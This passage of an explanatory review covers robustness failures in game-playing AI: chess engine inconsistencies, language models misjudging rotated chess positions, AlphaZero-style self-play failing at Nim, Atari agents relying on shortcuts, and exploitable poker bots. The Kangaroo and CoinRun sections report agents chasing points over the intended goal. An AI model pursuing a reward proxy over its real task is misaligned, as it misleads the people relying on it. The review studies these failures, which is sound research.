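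Stockfish 15.1 also failed all four checks. The researchers limited its search so that it played about as well as Leela at 400 visits, and 0.8 to 1.8 per cent of its evaluations differed by more than 0.5. These rates can't be compared directly with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its confidence is high enough, which exaggerates the differences. With its old handcrafted evaluation, Stockfish was more consistent at the same strength, but it needed about 50 times as much search to reach that strength. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the extra search.

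*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other studies of Stockfish. In 2023, Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions and found inconsistencies under every rule they tried. In 2025, Martin and colleagues reproduced those results at the original search depth of 10 plies, but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. They report that the differences vanished beyond a certain depth for each position.

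### What an inconsistency proves

A failed check proves that at least one evaluation is wrong, but not which one. A deeper search can often settle that, but then the tester is relying on the engine again. Passing a check shows only that the evaluations are consistent. An engine can give a fortress and its mirror image the same winning score and be wrong about both. A network whose output is averaged over every orientation of the board passes the rotation check automatically, whether or not the average is correct.

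A failed consistency check doesn't prove that the engine would play a wrong move. The engine can choose the same move even when it gives two equivalent positions very different scores, which is why Fluri and colleagues compared evaluations instead of moves. Even if the score drops sharply after a recommended move, the move may not be a mistake, since the position may already have been lost and the first score too optimistic.

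The measured rates suggest that such errors decide few games. If an engine plays 40 middlegame moves per game and 0.03 per cent of them change its evaluation by more than 0.5, such a change occurs in about 1.2 per cent of games. In some of those games the evaluation rises, which does the engine no harm, and in others the opponent fails to exploit the error.

### Chess transformers and language models

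Newer studies have used unusual chess positions to test systems that learned from recorded moves or from text. The systems' failures show how much of the rules and geometry of chess they have learned. The failures are weak evidence of how superhuman engines go wrong, because these systems play far worse than Leela or Stockfish.

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes a transformer with 270 million parameters, trained to copy Stockfish's moves in more than 500 million positions. It plays without search, and no code prevents it from choosing an illegal move. The training data excluded positions with more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. When tested on these positions, the transformer chose a legal move in 97.2 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent of ordinary ones.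 Its agreement with Stockfish's first choice fell from 56 to 30 per cent.

On boards with two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights against a lone king, 90 per cent of the program's moves were still legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. The second figure probably understates how well it played, since White must have many winning moves on such a board.

The researchers also had the transformer play two chess variants. Chess960 starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. In tournaments against five deliberately weakened engines, the transformer finished third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde. Its ratings on the website Lichess were 1550 in standard chess, 1571 in Chess960 and 1178 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it kept its rating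 in Chess960 because its human opponents also rely on familiar openings, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position.

Hu and colleagues gave six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, written descriptions of chess positions. One test used 500 pairs, each made up of a position without pawns and the same position rotated 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within the value of three pawns of each other for more than 10.6 per cent of the pairs. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions and called 1,324 of those illegal, often because they counted a second king that wasn't there. The notation lists the board row by row, and rotation puts White's pieces where Black's usually appear.

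In another pair, the second position swapped White's and Black's set-ups. Stockfish correctly reversed the sign of its evaluation, scoring the original at −447 centipawns for White and the swapped version at +425. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave −450 for both, wrongly scoring White as behind in the swapped version. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made such errors more common.

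In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested Leela and several language models on the same set of well-known openings, positions from random play, and positions with pieces scattered at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2 per cent of the openings and 72 per cent of the scattered positions. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 0.2 and 51.6 per cent.

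Leela made no illegal moves, but this is not evidence about its network, because ordinary code gives an engine the list of legal moves to choose from. Move quality is more informative. With two seconds per position, Leela lost an average of 4 to 54 centipawns per move, depending on position type. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 12 centipawns in the openings and 299 in the scattered positions, though Pleiss and colleagues counted each illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

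## Nim: a simple winning rule that self-play fails to learn

Nim is an old game that children play with counters or matches, arranged in several heaps. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives the true result of every position, so testing a program on Nim requires no consistency checks.

### The winning rule

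The mathematician Charles Bouton published the complete solution to Nim in 1901. A player writes the heap sizes in binary and combines them by exclusive-or to get the nim-sum, which has a 1 in every column with an odd number of 1s and a 0 in every other column. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise, that player can win by making a move that brings it to zero.

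With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation looks like this:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum: 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column has an odd number of 1s. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1, which removes the 1 from that column and leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5 with a nim-sum of zero.

The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, which switches at least one column between even and odd. Any move from a nim-sum of zero therefore makes it nonzero. If the nim-sum is nonzero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and the player can reduce that heap to a size that makes every column even. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who keeps restoring zero eventually takes the last counter.

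Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available. Chess and Go are not, because each player uses only their own pieces or stones. A theorem from the 1930s shows that every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The nim-sum therefore also solves combinations of other such games, once a player knows the equivalent heap for each part.

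### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026 (Queen Mary University of London, *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows*). The smallest game started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger games added a heap of 11 and then one of 13.

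The program's network was an LSTM, which reads its input one element at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers chose it because an LSTM can in principle compute whether a count is odd or even. The network's input was a string with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each already taken and a −1 between heaps.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
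| Visits per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Value network's accuracy | about 90% | just over 60% | about 50% |
| Accuracy of calling every position won | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

On five heaps, the policy network picked a winning move far more often than random choice. This advantage shrank quickly as the game grew, and on seven heaps the network did hardly better than random.

Zhou and Riis treat 50 per cent as chance when judging the value network, but most Nim positions are won for the player to move. In the five-heap game, whatever the first four heaps contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the last heap gives a nim-sum of zero, which is a loss for the player to move. A network that labelled every position as won would therefore score 90 per cent, the same as the trained network. The trained network did tell some won and lost positions apart, but its score doesn't show how well. On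 seven heaps it did much worse than it would have by labelling every position as won, probably because the player to move goes on to win from about half the positions in a self-play game. A network that learns nothing else from such games will give estimates close to even.

The program's Elo rating, measured against its earlier versions, kept rising on five and six heaps but levelled off on seven after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it wins from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position. A program can become a champion by memorising a few openings and steering into positions it knows.

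The training was small by AlphaZero's standards. If each round used 100 games, as the description suggests, 500 rounds amount to 50,000 games. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try every design and setting, and they do not claim to have proved that AlphaZero cannot master Nim.

### How far search made up for it

In the five-heap starting position, the policy network assigned a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, which is to take the whole heap of 9. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it assigned 97.4 per cent to a losing move, taking eight counters from the largest heap. The only winning move is to take seven from that heap, and the search had tried it about nine times after more than four million visits.

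The value network correctly rated the position after taking eight as lost, but it must have misjudged the position after taking seven, because a single good evaluation would have made the search return to that move. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a simple conventional program could solve it completely with far less computation.

Search did find the winning move in a six-heap position where the only way to win was to take the entire heap of 10. The policy network gave other moves higher probabilities, but the highest was only 47.4 per cent, so the search could explore alternatives more. The winning move received 0.3 per cent of the first 1,024 visits, 54 per cent of 65,536 and 99 per cent of four million.

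From the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network rated all 49 legal moves about equally and the value network called every resulting position roughly even. Three moves win: reducing the 9 to 6, the 11 to 4 or the 13 to 2. After four million visits, the second had 1.15 per cent of the visits and the third 0.65 per cent, both less than an equal share. (The paper gives the first incorrectly, as taking seven counters from the 9.)

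These agents are not superhuman at Nim. A person can learn the winning rule in minutes and, by calculating carefully, would beat them from any winning position. The comparison is slightly unfair because the person is taught the rule, while the program has to discover it. Even so, a method that produced superhuman Go play from only the rules of the game failed to find a much simpler winning strategy for Nim.

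### Why a parity is hard to learn

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one binary column, and changing one counter can reverse it.

Suppose a board has one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps that each hold one counter or none. The player to move should reduce the 2 to 1 if the number of single counters is odd, and remove the heap if it is even. If just one of the hundred heaps is covered, the other 99 give no information about which move is right. In chess or Go, a player who sees only part of the board can usually still tell something about who is winning.

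Neural networks normally learn by improving on rough patterns. In chess, a network that has learned that the side with more material tends to win already predicts results better than chance, and training can refine that pattern. On random Nim boards with a hundred heaps, a network that tracks 99 of them predicts no better than one that tracks none, so training has almost no rough pattern to improve.

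Self-play makes this worse because it labels positions by who won the game. One mistake reverses the result in Nim, so many labels are wrong while the program plays badly. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) simulated this by training networks on strings of increasing difficulty, some of them wrongly labelled. An earlier version of *Impartial Games*, also by Zhou and Riis, reports that when more than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, the model could not predict the parity of 100-digit strings better than by guessing.

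Two control experiments on five heaps tested the explanation. In one, the researchers replaced the network with tables that store a separate policy and value for each position. The policy table reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the network's, which suggests that self-play itself can produce useful training data. But a table only memorises, so it can't help with positions that never came up in training.

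In the other experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in this version is always to take one counter, and the same network learned it within ten rounds. This result shows that the code and the board representation worked. It is weaker evidence about parity, because taking one counter is correct in every position and the network could learn to do it using almost no information about the board.

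### Networks that can handle parity

Researchers have built neural networks with hand-set weights that compute parity perfectly, so the difficulty lies mainly in learning it from examples. Training goes faster if it starts with strings that contain few 1s. Self-play provides something similar, since the last positions of a Nim game are nearly empty, but this evidently doesn't help enough to overcome the wrong labels and the larger boards.

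Step-by-step computation helps with parity because a program can go through the digits and switch between "odd" and "even" at each 1. According to the review by Zhou and Riis, PonderNet, a network that varies its number of steps with the input, reached near-perfect accuracy on parity. The LSTM in the Nim program also processes its input step by step, but this did not ensure that it would learn the right procedure.

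In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) trained two small networks on a million Nim positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, labelled with all the winning moves. One network received only the current position, and the other also received the position before the opponent's last move. On test positions, the first chose a winning move about 8 per cent of the time, close to random play, and the second did so more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

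The second network had an easier problem because the earlier position in every example had a nim-sum of zero, which means the new nim-sum depends only on the heap the opponent changed. Suppose the opponent faces heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and reduces the 5 to 3. The new nim-sum is the exclusive-or of 5 and 3, which is 6. The exclusive-or of 4 and 6 is 2, so reducing the 4 to 2 restores the nim-sum to zero. This shortcut helps a player keep a winning position, but it doesn't help them find the first winning move from an arbitrary one.

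The first network's failure is more informative because it had perfect labels and no self-play, so noisy game results can't be the only obstacle. Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and weights of fixed range and precision cannot stay a practical size and still compute the nim-sum as the number of heaps grows. Because the proof is about growing numbers of heaps, it doesn't explain a failure on seven heaps.

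In a further experiment, Riis used play itself to work out the nim-sum. If both players always take one counter, the player who moves last reveals whether the total number of counters is odd, which gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Three similar strategies reveal the other digits. A network that had learned to imitate all four strategies classified all 2,000 test positions correctly, compared with 76.8 per cent of positions when only the first was used. Riis designed the strategies by hand, and nobody has shown that self-play would discover them.

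### A related test on Chomp and Connect Four

No independent team appears to have repeated the Nim experiment. The closest test is in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, where Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Chomp and Connect Four and checked their moves with exact solvers. Chomp is an impartial game played on a grid of squares. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

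On square boards, the program found the winning move at every opportunity in the sample games. The first player has a simple way to win on these boards, which is to leave one row and one column of equal length, then copy each of the opponent's moves on the other side. Rectangular boards have no such shortcut, and the program played no perfect game in 60 on either board size. It typically went wrong on the first move.

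| Training | 9×10 board: winning moves found | 10×11 board: winning moves found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 60.9% | 47.4% |
| With recent positions as extra input | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| With the solver's answers added | 94.8% | 100% |

Recent positions did not help, probably because a move in Chomp changes the available options less locally than a move in Nim. The solver's answers helped a lot. The program that played perfectly from the start of the 10×11 game was a champion in the terms used for Nim, but it was not an expert, since it found only 29 of 35 winning moves from random positions.

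Connect Four complicates the parity explanation. It is not impartial and has no nim-sum rule, yet the standard program matched the solver on only 78.5 per cent of moves and again played no perfect games. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some moves that did not match may still have won. Even so, imperfect play by a small self-play program does not by itself show that parity is the cause.

### Parity in chess and Go

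Zhou and Riis suggest that some chess and Go positions also depend on parity. In chess, the most likely candidates are zugzwang positions, where the result can depend on which side has one more harmless waiting move.

Their direct evidence is a chess position they composed to imitate a small Nim-like game. Neither side can safely move on the right of the board, so the outcome depends on pawn moves on the left. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 per cent and the winning one 20.7 per cent. But its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search preferred it after three visits.

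They also show a position from a game against Stockfish in which Leela did not find a forced checkmate in five moves, even after more than a million visits. That is a much more serious error, but they do not connect it with parity. They do not analyse any Go position of this kind.

Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) introduced the Nim study with the Go positions in which engines lose to relative newcomers. The explanations for the two failures differ. Wu's theory of ring-shaped groups is that KataGo relies on a shortcut that nearly always works. On seven-heap Nim, however, the network learned no useful approximation to start from.

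## Atari games made easier for people and harder for agents

Unlike the Nim programs, which failed at the game they had trained on, programs that play Atari video games do extremely well at the games they trained on. But small changes to a game, including some that make it easier for people, can lower their scores to the level of random play.

### How agents reached superhuman scores

Researchers test reinforcement learning on games from the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, which they run on an emulator. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In these games, the reward is the score.

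In 2013 DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from the pixels on the screen. The standard version receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates how many points each joystick action will eventually bring. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and training corrects the estimates using the points the agent then scores. Unlike a Go engine, it does not search ahead. Later agents improved on DQN, and by 2020 one had passed the human level on all 57 games in the usual set, according to *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025).

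The human level is a score that professional game testers reached. If A is the agent's score, H the testers' and R that of a player who moves at random, then

human-normalised score = (A − R) / |H − R|

and anything above 1 counts as superhuman. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the testers scored 30.5 and random play scores 1.7. An agent that scores 391 therefore has a normalised score of 389.3 / 28.8, or about 13.5. Yet a perfect game of Breakout is worth 864 points. The testers were not the best players of each game, so "superhuman" sets a much lower bar here than in Go or chess.

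### Early tests on altered games

In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) tested agents on variations of Breakout that the agents had not trained on, including one with the paddle moved slightly. Their program, which learned rules of cause and effect about objects, handled the changes better than two standard kinds of deep-learning agent.

Other researchers found that DQN agents failed on more complex versions of their games. But people also do worse when a game gets harder, so a lower score doesn't show that an agent learned the original game in the wrong way. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that simplifications make a better test, because a player who understands a game should do at least as well when it gets easier.

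### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, the agent and a simple program built into the game use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. The final score is the agent's points minus the program's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found by accident that agents can play Pong well without watching the ball. Their agent received a list of objects and the distances between them, and they converted its trained network into a decision tree that people can read. The tree's moves depended mostly on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

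This works because the built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. Staying level with the ball and staying level with the opponent's paddle therefore lead to nearly the same moves and points. Training rewards only points, so it does not favour following the ball. It may even favour following the paddle, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle does not. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a program relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer throughout training.

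The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play. Ordinary agents that learn from pixels also fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed this weakness. They marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that was following the ball.

A missing paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could by itself disrupt a network's play. A second version, called Lazy Enemy, avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. During that time, the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. The change should not make the game harder, because the opponent starts moving later.

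The games' source code is not public, so the researchers made such changes by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 games made this way. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. On Pong, their average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent became lazy. Agents trained on the lazy version from the start scored 18.1, so the altered game is not harder to learn.

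### Agents and people on the same changes

In the first HackAtari experiment, PPO's score fell on all nine variations, while people's average score rose on all except a version of Boxing in which the player can punch with only one arm. Some of the human averages came from as few as three people.

In the much larger 2025 study, Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six training methods on 32 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play. The researchers also analysed results from 128 of the people they recruited online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version for 15. The table gives scores before and after the change for 10 of the 15 games that people played. IMPALA is a training method that ran on many machines at once and used a more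 complex network than the others.

| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
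| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars in pursuit | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road full of traffic. Crossing is trivial when the cars are stopped, yet DQN never managed it in a typical game. IMPALA did best overall. Its average stayed above the testers' level on the altered games, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 and got worse on Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. The researchers suggest that people may have done worse on Ms. Pac-Man because they were tired, or because they had learned safe routes that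 the new maze did not have.

Not every agent's score fell. In one version of Asterix, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much in that version, so raw scores can mislead. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score from each figure and calculate

change = [(score after − random after) − (score before − random before)] / |score before − random before|

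In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. On the altered game, DQN's lead over random play falls from 39.6 points to 5.6 (−86 per cent), while people's lead rises from 5.4 points to 8.4 (+55 per cent). The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because the human gain is only three points and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two human scores overlap widely. DQN's lead on the altered game is still about the same as people's lead on the original.

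The study also gave people two advantages. They always played the altered version second, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could adapt during their 15 minutes with it, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Practice is unlikely to explain the largest gains, in Freeway, Kangaroo and Seaquest, where the confidence intervals before and after the change don't overlap.

### When the source of points disappears

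Some of the zeros in the table probably have a different cause from the Pong result. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But Delfosse and colleagues found in the HackAtari experiments that an agent can score about 4.5 times as many points by staying near the bottom and punching monkeys. The altered version removes the monkeys, so an agent that has learned only to punch them can't score. Similarly, agents in Seaquest mostly learn to shoot enemies.

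In Kangaroo, PPO also scored zero when it trained on the altered version, which has no monkeys. Without them, random moves almost never earn a point, so the agent gets no reward to learn from. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier for someone who knows the goal but harder for a program that has to discover it. The failure of agents trained on the original game still shows that they had learned to do what earned points rather than to rescue the joey, but it doesn't show that they had confused one cue with another.

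In the study that revealed the Pong shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues instead gave their object-based agent extra reward for moving towards the joey. It then completed the level every time.

### Remedies

The Pong shortcut is easy to fix if someone knows about it. When the researchers removed the opponent's paddle from the list of objects, the agent learned to play both the original game and the version with the hidden opponent. It won points with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

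Giving an agent objects instead of raw pixels helps it cope with some changes to a game, even if nobody has identified the shortcut. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-based PPO agents. One that received only the outlines of objects scored 259 in Breakout and 256 after the colours changed, whereas the pixel-based agent fell from 391 to 4. Against the lazy Pong opponent, the outline agent fell from 19 to 12, a far smaller drop than the pixel-based agent's. The agents that used decision trees did best, with losses below 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large losses, and in Kangaroo without monkeys the object-based agents scored nothing either.

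How the program describes an object's position also matters. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) measured positions from the player's character instead of from the corner of the screen. An object five pixels to the player's right then produces the same input wherever the two are, so the agent has to learn the right response only once. On a set of HackAtari variations, the paper's transformer agent lost 4 per cent of its performance with these relative positions and 30 per cent with absolute ones. An ordinary pixel-based agent lost only 7 per cent, so these variations were evidently mild for it, and relative positions gave little advantage over pixels. The advantage was much larger when the researchers shifted the whole picture slightly, which reduced the pixel-based agent's performance by 88 per cent and that of the agent with relative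 positions by about 1 per cent.

Another option is to vary the game during training so that a shortcut stops working. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly, partly to make such training practical. They have not yet reported results from training this way. When they trained PPO agents on unmodified versions of 15 games, the agents again performed worse under most of the changes to those games.

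Varying a game during training helps only if it breaks the correlation between the intended goal and what the agent might learn to do instead. In CoinRun, a platform game, the computer generates a new level each time, but the coin that the player must collect is always at the end, so training never separates collecting the coin from reaching the end. Agents trained on it learned to run to the end of the level, and when researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end anyway.

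### Whether the test is fair

An obvious objection is that these agents were not trained to generalise. Each one trained on a single fixed game and learned to score highly in it. Watching the opponent's paddle is a good way to do that, and agents that train on the lazy version learn to beat it. But people come to the experiment already knowing that a red ball bounces like a white one and that stopped cars are harmless.

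The objection is right that the agents did what their training rewarded, but this doesn't justify the usual interpretation of their scores. DQN's developers presented it in 2015 as a step towards agents that apply past experience to new situations, and testing an agent on the game it trained on can't measure that ability. Nor does a high score require a good internal model of the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examines agents that learn partly by predicting what will happen next. In five such agents, the predictive part was much weaker than the agent's play, and this gap was widespread across 26 Atari games.

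Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in *JAXtari* that some modifications alter the goal or the best strategy, which makes a lower score hard to interpret. Recolouring the ball in Breakout is a fair test of whether an agent has learned to follow it, but adding police cars to Bank Heist is a much less clear test because people also did slightly worse.

The objection is much weaker against the board-game failures. The Atari tests change the rules or the picture after training, which makes them closer to testing a chess program on variants of chess. A lazy opponent, for example, appears in Pong only if someone rewrites the console's memory. An opponent can reach a ring-shaped group in Go or a fortress in chess with legal moves under the rules the engine trained on, and the engine's task was always to play such positions well.

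## Poker, Dota 2 and StarCraft II: strong programs and opponents built to exploit them

In games with hidden cards or hidden units, developers have long expected opponents to look for weaknesses. If a poker player bets only with good cards, opponents soon stop calling, so good play has to be partly random. Researchers have designed several training methods that make programs harder to exploit, but some programs that win competitions still lose heavily to an opponent that knows their strategy.

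### Regret and equilibrium in poker

Many strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation. A program's regret for an action is how much more it would have won by taking that action. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock against paper loses a point. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so its regrets are 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, it next plays in proportion to its regrets, choosing paper a third of the time and scissors two-thirds. It keeps adding up its regrets as play continues.

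After T rounds, the total regret under such a rule is at most k√T for some constant k, so the average regret is at most k/√T and shrinks towards zero. If both players follow the rule and neither has an average regret above ε, each player's average strategy has an exploitability of at most 2ε. Playing four times as many rounds halves this limit. Ordinary self-play, which keeps only the latest strategy, has no such guarantee.

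Counterfactual regret minimisation applies the rule separately in every situation that a player can distinguish, such as holding certain cards after certain bets. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) notes that low regret in every situation guarantees low regret in the whole game. But the program has to store numbers for each situation, and researchers have managed this only for games with up to about 10^14 situations. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, is about that large, and a program called Cepheus essentially solved it in 2015.

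In the no-limit game, players can bet any number of their chips, and the game can have more than 10^160 decision points. Developers therefore solve a smaller version, called an abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bets some other amount, the program responds as if it were one of the allowed bets. The guarantee of low exploitability applies only to the smaller game.

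### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, estimated how exploitable no-limit poker programs are. An exact best response to such a program takes too much computation, so they built a simple opponent, called local best response, that looks one action ahead.

It starts by treating every pair of private cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take that action with those cards. Suppose a program is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and raises with 80 per cent of its strong hands and 20 per cent of its weak ones. After a raise, the probability that its hand is strong is 80 per cent.

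The method then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. If *w* is its chance of having the better hand, calling is worth

w × pot − (1 − w) × amount to call

For a bet of size *a*, let *f* be the chance that the program folds and *w′* the chance of beating the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + a) − (1 − w′) × (amount to call + a)]

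For example, with a pot of 10, nothing to call and *w* = 0.4, checking is worth 4. A bet of 10 that makes the program fold half the time and leaves *w′* = 0.3 is worth 5 + 0.5 × (6 − 7) = 4.5, so the method bets. Because the method plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a perfect opponent would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mBB) per hand. In each hand, one player pays a forced bet called the big blind and the other pays half as much, and the two swap roles every hand. A player who always folds therefore loses 750 mBB per hand on average. The table shows how much local best response won against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, and against an experimental program that distinguishes every hand but considers only a few bet sizes.

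| Options for local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Experimental program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Also bet the pot or everything, in the last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

After allowing for statistical error, each competition program tested loses more than 3,180 mBB per hand to the opponent that exploits it most, over four times as much as a player who always folds. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, losing by only about 12 and 17 mBB per hand. Slumbot had also beaten Act1 directly, although Act1 was less exploitable by this test. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winner.

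Local best response won heavily against the competition programs even with bet sizes that they almost always include, so most of their losses came from treating different hands as identical. The experimental program doesn't treat different hands as identical, but was vulnerable to unfamiliar bets instead.

It also shows how much a weak attacker can miss. With the bet sizes it had been built for, a true best response won 90 mBB per hand from it, while local best response lost 536 mBB per hand. Local best response also bet too early when it could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, and won only 763 mBB per hand from Slumbot.

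Lisý and Bowling concluded that no-limit poker needed a substantially different approach. DeepStack, which they helped develop, recalculates its strategy during each hand instead of relying on one fixed abstraction. Its developers reported in *Science* in 2017 that local best response lost to it by more than 350 mBB per hand. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that DeepStack was close to unexploitable, because local best response also lost to a program with a known weakness.

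### OpenAI Five's public trial

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight in real time to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

OpenAI's first Dota program, which played one-on-one, had beaten top professionals. In 2017 OpenAI let visitors to a tournament try to beat it by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts their successful tricks into three kinds. In one, called creep pulling, a player kept luring away the bot's new creeps until dozens were chasing them around the map.

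Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned by self-play, playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. The researchers also varied the heroes and equipment to expose it to more situations. The program played a reduced form of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none.

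OpenAI did not know whether the new program had weaknesses like the old one's, so it let anyone play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April. The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Without those games, its win rate was 99.0 per cent.

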